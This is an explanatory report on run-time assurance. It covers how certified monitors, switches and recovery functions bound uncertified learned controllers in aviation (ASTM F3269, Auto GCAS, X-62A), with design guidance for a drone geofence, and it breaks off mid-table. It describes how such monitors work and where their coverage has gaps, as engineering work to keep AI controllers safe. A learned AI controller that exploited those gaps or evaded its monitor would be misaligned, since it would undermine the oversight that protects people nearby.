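# Run-time assurance in aviation as a precedent for certifying learned robot controllers

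## What run-time assurance is and why aviation wrote a standard for it

Run-time assurance (RTA) keeps a machine safe while it runs a function that nobody has been able to certify. A separate, certified monitor watches that function or the machine's resulting behavior, and switches control to a certified backup when the machine comes too close to a safety limit. The uncertified function can be a neural network, a commercial product with no development records, or a human pilot. Engineers have used the idea since the 1990s under several names, and in 2017 the standards body ASTM International turned it into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Builders of robots with learned controllers now face much the same problem that led aviation to write the standard.

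### How aviation certifies software

Developers ordinarily rely on design-time assurance, which means showing before flight, through requirements, reviews and tests, that a function behaves as specified. The main documents are ARP4754A, from the engineering society SAE International, which covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the US body RTCA, which covers the software. Engineers assign each function a design assurance level (DAL) based on how severe its failure would be, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level determines how many DO-178C objectives the developer must meet and how many of them need an independent check.

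The method centres on a chain of records, which *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes in detail. The developer writes high-level requirements, refines them into low-level ones, writes source code from those, and keeps trace records that run in both directions. An inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and test.

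Reviewers then check that every requirement has a test. After that, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. Code that no requirement-based test reaches is a warning sign, because either someone forgot a requirement or the code does something nobody asked for. The measure gets stricter as the level rises. Level C requires tests that run every statement, Level B adds every branch, and Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

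*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No test campaign comes close to that, so regulators rely on evidence about how the developer built the software as well as on test results.

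### Why a neural network does not fit

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes requirements for individual weights or can tell an inspector what would go wrong if one were 0.09 instead of 0.07. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace these values to particular functions of the network, so a network cannot practically meet DO-178C's traceability objectives where the standard applies them to the network itself.

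The coverage objective fails differently, because the developer can meet it and learn almost nothing. The code that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and it follows nearly the same path whatever the input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which one randomly picked test input covered 100% of the code. They also rule out treating the weights as a configuration table, which DO-178C lets developers load as a separate data file. The developer must then verify all the behaviour that the file produces, which is feasible for a small table but not for a large network.

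The same paper argues that a network can still pass at Level D under the existing rules, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at that level and the trained network can stand in for those requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier*, on a later project by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, goes one level higher, to Level C, with a camera system that reads airport signs. The DAL such a system needs depends on how it is used, not on its technology. If it only shows signs to a pilot, it needs DAL D. If it triggers warnings or automatic braking during taxi, it needs DAL C. If it guides an aircraft that taxies itself, it needs DAL B or A.

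To reach DAL C, the team ran two networks side by side. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from two different flight simulators. A safety monitor compares their answers and marks the output invalid when the networks name different signs or place the sign in clearly different parts of the image. The team argues that each network then needs only DAL D. This is partway to run-time assurance, but the monitor detects only disagreement, so it misses an error when both networks misread a sign in the same way. The team also chose the overlap threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to catch a known share of errors.

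The existing rules cover systems of low and perhaps medium criticality, and a network that flies an aircraft is more critical than that. New rules for machine learning have been slow to arrive. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE began joint work on a standard in 2019, and SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how compatible existing standards are with machine learning. The European regulator EASA was still moving toward domain-specific requirements in September 2026, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Run-time assurance avoids the wait by certifying the system around the network instead of the network itself.

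### From Simplex to F3269

The architecture came out of industrial control. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a way to install new control software on a plant without shutting the plant down or endangering it if the new software fails. The paper demonstrates the architecture, called Simplex, on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, who co-wrote the paper, generalised the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

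*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) shows the logic with a toy example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is provably correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so the programmer could replace the fast program with another one, or with a person sorting by hand, without redoing the proof.

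Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is "correct". Sha's solution was to check whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the machine carries out the command. The system accepts the complex controller's command if it passes this test and rejects it otherwise. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

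Sha required that faults in the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple part, that the simple part run on time, and that it work correctly under every fault the designers assumed. Much of what F3269 later required of designers spells out these demanding conditions.

Two lines of work carried the idea into aviation. One was research, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, trace in their paper *ASTM F3269*. In 2013, Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name "run time assurance" to the Simplex idea. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues extended it to adaptive flight control, with several backups and with monitors at several levels, from the inner control loop up to mission planning. In 2016, Hook and colleagues looked at cheap off-the-shelf autopilots for small piloted aeroplanes. They pointed out that the uncertified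 function need not be a complete black box, and that any assurance work its maker has already done can still earn some credit.

Hook and Skoog trace the other line to automatic ground collision avoidance for the F-16 fighter in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of slides for a NASA project. From 2012 NASA restructured that software to fit other kinds of aircraft, and from 2015 it combined several such protections on small drones, in an architecture with multiple monitors. By their account, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) greeted this work as the "golden ring" for certifying autonomy, and ASTM set up a working group to capture the concept. Hook and Skoog have a stake in the project, and Nagarajan and colleagues give more of the credit to Simplex and the Air Force studies. The accounts are compatible, and both end with ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to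 Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), known as F3269-17. The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

### One control cycle

F3269 calls the uncertified function the complex function and surrounds it with four types of assured component: an input manager, a safety monitor, an RTA switch and one or more recovery functions. A component is "assured" if enough evidence shows an acceptable level of rigour. A safety assessment of the aircraft sets that level.

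The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project, one of the examples Nagarajan and colleagues describe, used run-time assurance to enforce a virtual fence that kept an unmanned cargo aircraft away from populated ground. Suppose a neural network steers such an aircraft.

Sensor data first reach the input manager, which conditions them by discarding or flagging values that cannot be right. In ASTM's example, a compass heading is stored as a 32-bit number, which can hold values in the billions, but a heading outside 0 to 360 degrees is invalid. The input manager also checks dynamic consistency by comparing independent measurements against a known model of how the aircraft moves. If the satellite position jumps two kilometres in a second while the airspeed reads 40 metres per second, one of them is wrong.

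The safety monitor uses the checked data to compare the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which is set far enough inside the predefined bound for a recovery to finish in time. The designer can configure it to monitor the aircraft's behaviour, the network's commands, the output that reaches the aircraft, or any combination of these. If it monitors the commands, they must also pass through the input manager, because they come from an unassured source. The monitor must select exactly one source of control at every moment.

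The monitor sends that selection to the RTA switch, a deliberately simple component that responds only to the monitor and always passes on exactly one output. While the aircraft is well clear of the fence, the switch passes on the network's output. Once the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, and the switch passes on that function's commands instead. In ALAADy, the recovery function terminates the flight before the aircraft can reach people. In other designs, it might turn the aircraft back toward the route, after which the monitor can return control to the network. A recovery function may use only assured data, and its output must be ready at the moment of selection. If the aircraft still crosses the predefined bound, ASTM counts that as a failure of the whole RTA system, even if it began with a bad command from the network.

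Hobbs and colleagues put the same cycle into a compact mathematical form. Let *x* be the state of the machine (position, speed and so on) and *u*_des the command that the complex function wants. The RTA mechanism is then a function that turns the pair into the command the machine receives:

(*x*, *u*_des) → *u*_act

It must keep the state within the safety constraints and, where that leaves room, should keep *u*_act as close as possible to *u*_des. With a switch of the F3269 kind, *u*_act is either the network's unchanged command or the recovery function's command. The main attraction of this approach is that nothing in the formula depends on how the network arrived at *u*_des. The proof of safety therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

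However, the proof is about a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues say it becomes invalid if the real machine departs far enough from that model. They also see run-time assurance as adding to confidence in the main controller, not replacing it. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. A network that keeps hitting its limits would leave an aircraft flying on its backup much of the time, which may be safe but defeats the purpose of having the network.

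### What the 2021 edition changed, and what it leaves out

ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows how much of the text the working group rewrote.

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What the RTA system keeps within limits | An unmanned aircraft in flight | A "larger system", from a whole aircraft to one subsystem |
| Complex function | Software whose effects are hard to predict | Any software or hardware without accepted design assurance |
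| Word for trusted parts | "Pedigreed" | "Assured" |
| Monitoring | One safety monitor | One or more monitoring functions, with an arbitrator where they may conflict |
| Human role | Human response time counts toward recovery time | A human may be the complex function or a recovery function |

For anyone outside aviation, the most important change is the "larger system." Nagarajan and colleagues explain that run-time assurance can bound a sensor-fusion algorithm, an engine or an actuator, although readers could easily mistake it for a way of certifying only drone autopilots. The applicant and the regulator agree on what the larger system is.

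The new definition of the complex function changes the test from how a function behaves to what evidence exists for it. A perfectly predictable car part with years of good service now counts as a complex function if its maker cannot produce aviation paperwork. The standard therefore covers any gap in evidence, and machine learning is one case among several.

The working group also wanted the requirements to state what each component must achieve and let the designer decide how. The 2021 text has 32 numbered requirements, nine for the system as a whole and the rest divided among the four components. One requires the designer to prevent harmful jolts when control is transferred, without prescribing how.

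A system can now use several monitors, each covering different conditions or using a different method, and the arbitrator turns their recommendations into a single choice. A person can also provide recovery. In one example from the standard, a pilot is the second line of recovery behind the certified backup of a machine-learning autopilot. In another, a safety pilot on the ground is the catch-all recovery function for an experimental aircraft with a neural network in its flight controls. The 2021 edition is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval.

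The 2017 edition warned that repeated recoveries in a single mission may be a sign that the complex function is not performing properly. An operator can watch for this without special equipment, but unfortunately the advice is no longer in the main text.

ASTM F3269 does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which designers must handle separately. It also does not apply outside the system's RTA coverage, the conditions in which both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist. It allows several RTA systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to control the same output. It does not assign assurance levels. A designer complies by deriving requirements from the standard, writing them into the specification of the larger system, and verifying them there. Compliance is not approval, and a regulator decides separately whether to accept the result.

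F3269-21 appears to be the latest edition. ASTM's catalogue lists it as active, and the contents list issued in May for ASTM's volume of aircraft standards still includes it (ASTM, 2026).

### The same problem in robots

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error. In a robot, it typically takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movements. Its maker can measure how often the robot completes a task, but that success rate doesn't show how often the robot might hit someone. A safety-rated function is much simpler, such as a speed limit or a protective stop (a stop that the robot's safety system commands to protect people). It is safety-rated because there is evidence of how reliably it works, which machinery standards grade as a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). Producing this evidence is routine engineering for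 a speed limit, but for a large network it is difficult for much the same reasons that applying DO-178C is. Putting a safety-rated function around the learned controller is therefore appealing, because the robot gets the network's dexterity, a simple function can still stop the arm, and the maker can retrain the network without starting the safety case again. Hobbs and colleagues already count robot arms and two-legged walking among the applications of run-time assurance, though F3269 remains a standard for aircraft.

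## Aircraft systems that already override a pilot or a learned controller

Aircraft had systems that overrule the pilot long before ASTM wrote F3269. Flight-envelope protection stops an airline pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from a fighter pilot who is about to hit the ground. More recently, the US Air Force has let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a research aircraft derived from the F-16, within automatic limits and with a human pilot ready to take over. All three are useful precedents for supervising a learned controller, though only the X-62A has one.

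### Flight-envelope protection on airliners

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which it can fly without stalling, breaking or going out of control. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends a demand to computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces and can cap the demand to keep the aircraft inside its envelope. Airbus brought this protection to airliners with the A320, which entered service in 1988. The rules that turn stick movements into surface movements are called control laws, and the A320 has three main levels of them. It flies in normal law when everything works and drops to alternate law or direct law when failures disable sensors or computers that the envelope protections need.

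| A320 limit | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1g to +2.5g (0g to +2g with flaps or slats out) | Same as normal law | None |
| Bank | 67° | None | None |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down (less nose up at low speed) | None | None |
| Angle of attack | Stays below the stall even with the stick fully back | A nose-down tendency that the pilot can override, plus a stall warning | Stall warning only |
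| Excess speed | The nose rises automatically | A nose-up tendency that the pilot can override | Overspeed warning only |

Load factor is lift divided by weight, so a passenger at 2.5g feels two and a half times as heavy as usual. The bank limit is closely related to the load-factor limit, because a level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2.56 at 67 degrees. A steeper level turn would need more lift than the load-factor limit allows. Airline pilots rarely bank anywhere near 67 degrees. If a pilot releases the stick at more than 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees by itself.

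Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls when this angle gets too large. The stalling angle changes with speed and flap setting, so the limit does too. Past a first threshold, the stick commands angle of attack directly, and pulling it all the way back gives the largest permitted angle.

The protections are lost when the equipment they depend on fails. For example, an A320 goes into alternate law if it loses two of the three units that process airspeed and angle-of-attack data, and then into direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear. The crew therefore loses protection while already dealing with a failure. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while in alternate law, after ice had blocked its speed probes and it had lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. Removing the limits after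 a failure makes sense on an Airbus because a trained pilot is still there to fly it. With a learned controller, a failure in the monitor's sensors would instead have to take control away from the network.

The Boeing 777, which Sha used as an example of an aircraft with a simpler controller in reserve, has softer limits. When the bank angle passes 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by continuing to turn it. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to 30 degrees. Near a stall, the control column gets heavier, but the pilot can still pull it. The pilot therefore has final authority on a Boeing, whereas the computers have it on an Airbus in normal law.

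The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot in an emergency pull the stick fully back at once, without feeling for the edge of a stall. After an A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that these limits had let the captain do this without risk of stalling. The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled about 5g, twice what an A320 would allow, while recovering from a dive over the Pacific, and landed the aircraft despite badly damaging it.

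The argument for soft limits depends on pilots sometimes knowing when it is right to exceed them, and being accountable for that decision. Neither condition holds for an unassured neural network, so F3269 has no provision for a complex function to exceed a predefined bound.

Airbus's accident statistics show a much lower rate of loss-of-control accidents in airliners with envelope protection than in the previous generation. This is encouraging, but the newer airliners also differ in other ways that may explain part of the drop. The figures also combine Airbus and Boeing types, so they don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer. False sensor data can also make envelope protection push the nose down when the aircraft is flying normally.

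The bigger difficulty with this precedent is that envelope protection supervises a pilot and software that are already trusted. The pilot has a licence, regular checks and thousands of hours of training. The control laws, at DAL A, are among the most heavily assured software in civil aviation. Airbus also gives the A320 two types of flight-control computer, with different hardware and software, so that one design error is less likely to disable both. The same computers fly the aircraft in ordinary conditions and impose the limits, so no boundary separates an untrusted part from a trusted one. Under the 2021 edition of F3269 a human can be the complex function, so envelope protection fits the standard's wording. But regulators approved it as a way to bound behaviour and never had to accept uncertified software at the controls.

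### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have blacked out under high g, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too hard on a target.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the F-16 came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

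Auto GCAS repeatedly uses the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system to predict the path it would follow if a recovery started now. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the buffer. Once the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5g, then releases control when it calculates that the aircraft will clear the ground. Because the system checks the predicted recovery rather than the present course, a pilot can dive straight at a mountain without triggering it, as long as there is still room to pull out.

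The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. An optimiser could often find a gentler or more efficient escape, but Hobbs and colleagues give good reasons for a fixed one: engineers can verify it in advance, old flight computers can handle it, and pilots recognise it from their training.

Auto GCAS is also designed to act very late. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the term "nuisance" for premature activations as well as false alarms. The developers measured lateness by "time available", which is zero at the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated its timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. From the results, the developers chose a threshold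 of 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time available than that counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

An F-16 falling as fast as the one over Arizona loses more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds. The late trigger keeps the system from interfering with the pilot, but it leaves less room for errors in the terrain map, the measured position or the model of how the aircraft pulls out. The pilot can choose a "norm" mode, with buffers that suit most flying, or a "min" mode, which shrinks the buffers for low-level flight and gives less protection.

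The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at a very high angle of attack, at too low a speed or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Under "do not interfere", it must stay inactive during landing, and the pilot must be able to turn it off.

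Each of these exceptions is a deliberate gap in RTA coverage. The gaps are tolerable because the F-16 still has a pilot, who is usually conscious and usually right. They would be much harder to defend if a neural network were in control. If a sensor fails and the monitor disengages, the network keeps operating unsupervised. Ranking "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" also assumes that an interruption is likely to do more harm than good. That may be true for a fighter pilot, but it would need evidence for a new learned controller.

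The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can save an unconscious pilot because it acts without the pilot's approval. The pilot keeps final authority and can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or switch the system off.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give the same count, so it probably leaves out any later saves. These results are strong because each save very likely prevented a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes, but that figure does not come from its service record.

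There is less evidence on false activations. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the Air Force's fighters, describes a test programme that ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups with no failures. If the fly-ups were independent trials, that record would put the failure rate below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. But they average 16 per flight, so the test pilots must have deliberately triggered most of them. The tests are good evidence that the recovery works when the aircraft needs it, but much weaker evidence of how often the system activates wrongly over years of ordinary flying. None of the figures here measures that rate.

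A low rate of false fly-ups matters because pilots can turn the system off, which removes the protection altogether. Hobbs and colleagues cite a study in which one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and this continued adoption suggests that pilots have not turned the system off on a large scale.

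Auto GCAS has a structure very similar to F3269's, with a monitor, a trigger threshold and a simple recovery that engineers verified in advance. It works without a model of what the pilot is thinking. But as Hobbs and Li point out, it contains no machine learning, and the "black box" it supervises is a human being. It shows that a simple automatic function can safely take control of an aircraft from an unpredictable controller, but not how often the function would have to act if that controller were a neural network, or what would happen if the network kept flying back toward the limit.

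### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to try out new flight controls. In late 2022 the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying it with learned controllers under a programme called Air Combat Evolution. The goal was to have them dogfight, or manoeuvre against another fighter at close range.

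Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the controllers learned by trial and error in billions of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. The simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team had to add one before live flights. Without such a rule, a controller may win in simulation with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. A monitor could stop those manoeuvres in flight, but it would have to interrupt constantly, so it made sense to also train the controller to respect the limits.

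The automatic protection on the X-62A is much older than the learned controllers. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, told the outlet that a trip can be "disconcerting", because for a moment the aircraft still seems to be getting worse. Gray said every test flight was nevertheless "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally.

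*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) treats the trips as a switching run-time assurance (RTA) system, with the safety pilot as the last line of defence. The trips confine experiments to a small envelope inside the F-16's full envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover after a trip. The variables they may monitor include angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor, bank and control-surface movement.

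These variables all describe the aircraft's own motion, so a network could keep every one within limits and still fly into another aircraft. For a proposed test in which a network joins formation with a piloted lead aircraft, the paper adds a separate RTA function for collision avoidance and a virtual fence. This function must stay within the trip limits, because a manoeuvre that set off a trip would disconnect it mid-recovery. The safety pilot watches for anything that both systems miss.

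The proposed test also keeps difficult conditions away from the network. It would take place by day, in clear weather, within a fixed altitude band that rules out hitting the ground, and with no other traffic nearby except perhaps a camera aircraft. If conditions went outside the plan, the pilots would take over and end the test. Restrictions like these are an easy way to get full RTA coverage, but they make a safe test flight weak evidence about operation without them.

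The dogfights took place in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme's 21 test flights. Under DO-178C, changes on that scale would require a lot of repeated verification. The team could make them quickly because the trips and the safety pilot did not depend on the software being changed.

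The learned controllers started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes against piloted F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The safety pilots could disconnect the learned controller at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. But at such distances, a human could not be relied on to correct a sudden turn the wrong way, so much of the safety must have come from the gradual build-up, the choice of manoeuvres and the controllers' training.

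In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while a learned controller flew it at more than 550 miles per hour against a piloted jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A flights had not yet included.

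In April 2026, flights in a programme called HAVE HEAT addressed the lack of sensors by giving AI agents live data from an infrared sensor pod, which they used to find and intercept airborne targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 completed intercepts over eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in which the school put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft and tested new safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. This programme is arguably more relevant to robots, because a robot's buyer may also want to install someone else's learned controller and set site-specific limits around it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports separate X-62A tests of a mathematical safety filter with a human pilot flying.

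DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16, fitted with an autonomy kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA attributes the arrangement's safety to that switch and does not mention automatic trips like those on the X-62A. If the switch is the main protection, this F-16 depends more than the X-62A does on the pilot noticing a problem in time.

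The X-62A is the only one of the three precedents in which an unassured learned controller flew the aircraft, but its record is short. Even if no safety pilot had to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. Kohler's account covers only the safety pilots' switch and omits how often an automatic trip disconnected a learned controller, which would be more useful for designing a monitor. Because recovery ends with a skilled pilot in the cockpit taking over, the flights can't show whether an automatic recovery function would have been enough.

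### The precedents beside the F3269 architecture

Of the three systems, Auto GCAS is closest to F3269 in structure and the X-62A is closest in purpose. None of them combines an uncertified learned controller with a fully automatic, certified recovery in routine service, which a robot working without a human supervisor would need.

| | F3269 | Envelope protection | Auto GCAS | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
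| What is supervised | Any function without accepted assurance | A licensed airline pilot | A fighter pilot | A learned controller |
| Safety monitor | One or more assured monitors | Part of the control laws | A predicted recovery path, checked against a terrain map | More than 200 limits on the aircraft's state, plus the safety pilot |
| Recovery | One or more assured recovery functions | Airbus caps the pilot's command; Boeing resists it | Roll to wings level and pull up at 5g | Stabilise the aircraft, then hand it to the safety pilot |
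| Basis for trusting the safety system | Evidence at a level set by a safety assessment | DAL A software in a certified airliner | A manoeuvre verified in advance and a long flight-test programme | Trips in use since the late 1990s, on an experimental aircraft |
| Final authority | The safety monitor, through the RTA switch | The computers in Airbus normal law; the pilot on a Boeing | The pilot, who can interrupt it or turn it off | The safety pilot |
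| Record | Not applicable | Decades of airline service, with fewer loss-of-control accidents | 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved; no service rate for false fly-ups | 21 flights in the dogfight programme and 27 intercepts in 2026; no count of automatic trips |

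## Set the limits, check coverage and compute the trigger point

The designer of an RTA system starts from a limit that the aircraft must never cross and works backward to the point where the monitor has to act. Along the way, the designer checks that a monitor and a recovery function both work in every condition the aircraft may meet. Most of the examples below use a small delivery drone, steered by a neural network, that must stay outside a geofence (a virtual fence) around a village.

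### Define the larger system and its bounds

The designer first decides which larger system to keep within limits, because this determines which quantities to bound. If the network steers the drone, the larger system is the whole aircraft, and the bounds are on its position, speed and altitude. If the network only estimates the drone's speed from camera images, the larger system could be the navigation unit, and the bound would be a maximum error in the estimate. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a designer can bound each part of a function as well as the whole function. The bound on the whole function is still necessary, because a drone can hit a hillside even when each part stays within its own limits.

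The predefined bounds come from the hazard analysis, which asks what could happen if the complex function fails. The drone could fall on someone in the village, hit another aircraft or hit the ground. A monitor cannot measure "danger to villagers", so the designer has to turn each hazard into a quantity that sensors can supply. For the proposed formation flight on the X-62A, Hobbs and colleagues write the collision bound as:

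√((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − ρ_c ≥ 0

E, N and U are the east, north and up positions of the wingman (W) and the lead aircraft (L), and ρ_c is the minimum safe separation. The left side is positive while the aircraft are more than ρ_c apart and reaches zero when their separation equals ρ_c.

For the village, the bound is the fence line. Its position depends on what the drone does after a failure. A drone that loses power at 100 metres keeps moving forward as it falls, so the fence must be far enough from the houses that the drone won't hit them.

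ASTM lets designers put safety margins in the predefined bounds, the trigger threshold or both. It makes sense to write down which uncertainty each margin covers. Otherwise, one engineer may move a bound out by 50 metres to allow for wind, and another may move the threshold in by 50 metres for the same reason.

### Check coverage

The designer next lists the conditions in which the aircraft may operate, including abnormal ones. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest describing them by speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range, or by whatever else matters for the function. The list is harder to write for a learned controller than for a human pilot, because the controller may fly the aircraft into states that no pilot would choose.

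For each recovery function, the designer works out where design-time evidence shows that it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor, the designer works out where it can detect misbehaviour. ASTM then defines RTA coverage as:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

The first bracket contains every condition in which at least one recovery function works, and the second every condition in which at least one monitor works. A condition is covered only if it is in both. Otherwise, the designer must add a monitor or recovery function, or disallow operation in that condition.

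Suppose the drone's fence monitor needs satellite positioning. One recovery function is a turn, which needs engine power, and the other is a parachute, which needs at least 50 metres of altitude.

| Condition | Fence monitor | Turn | Parachute | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, everything working | Works | Works | Works | Yes |
| 100 m, engine failed | Works | No power | Works | Yes |
| 30 m, everything working | Works | Works | Too low | Yes |
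| 30 m, engine failed | Works | No power | Too low | No |
| 100 m, satellite signal lost | No position | Works | Works | No |

Disallowing operation is easy in fog or darkness, because the operator can leave the drone on the ground. It is much harder for the two uncovered rows in the table, because the operator doesn't control whether the engine fails at 30 metres or the satellite signal degrades. The designer could require the drone to stay above 50 metres near the village, so that it can still use the parachute if the engine fails. For the satellite signal, the designer could add a monitor that lands the drone when the signal starts to degrade. In effect, the edge of coverage becomes another bound, with its own trigger threshold.

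One limit on Auto GCAS's coverage is speed. It warns the pilot when the F-16 is too slow for an automatic recovery, according to the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list. If a neural network were in control, an assured function would have to respond to that warning.

ASTM's formula can also overstate coverage. It counts a condition as covered if any monitor and any recovery function work there, even if they address different hazards. A terrain monitor paired with a manoeuvre that only avoids other aircraft would satisfy it. Nagarajan and colleagues more carefully require a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery function. Designers can avoid the problem by applying the formula to one hazard at a time.

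Gaps between monitors are a common error. Suppose a drone has one terrain monitor with a radar that works up to 80 metres above the ground, and another with a map that is accurate enough only above 100 metres. Neither monitor protects the drone between 80 and 100 metres. ASTM points out that coverage can consist of disconnected regions, and this drone would pass through the gap whenever it climbed from one region to the other. The monitors' ranges should therefore overlap.

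### The timing budget

The 2021 edition of F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery. The timing diagram in the 2017 edition, which ASTM has since removed, breaks these delays down more clearly. The times in this table are illustrative values for the drone.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Input delay | The sensors measure, and the input manager checks the data | 0.2 s |
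| Decision delay | The monitor detects the problem, and the RTA switch changes the source of control | 0.1 s |
| Start of recovery | The recovery function begins to manoeuvre the aircraft | 0.5 s |
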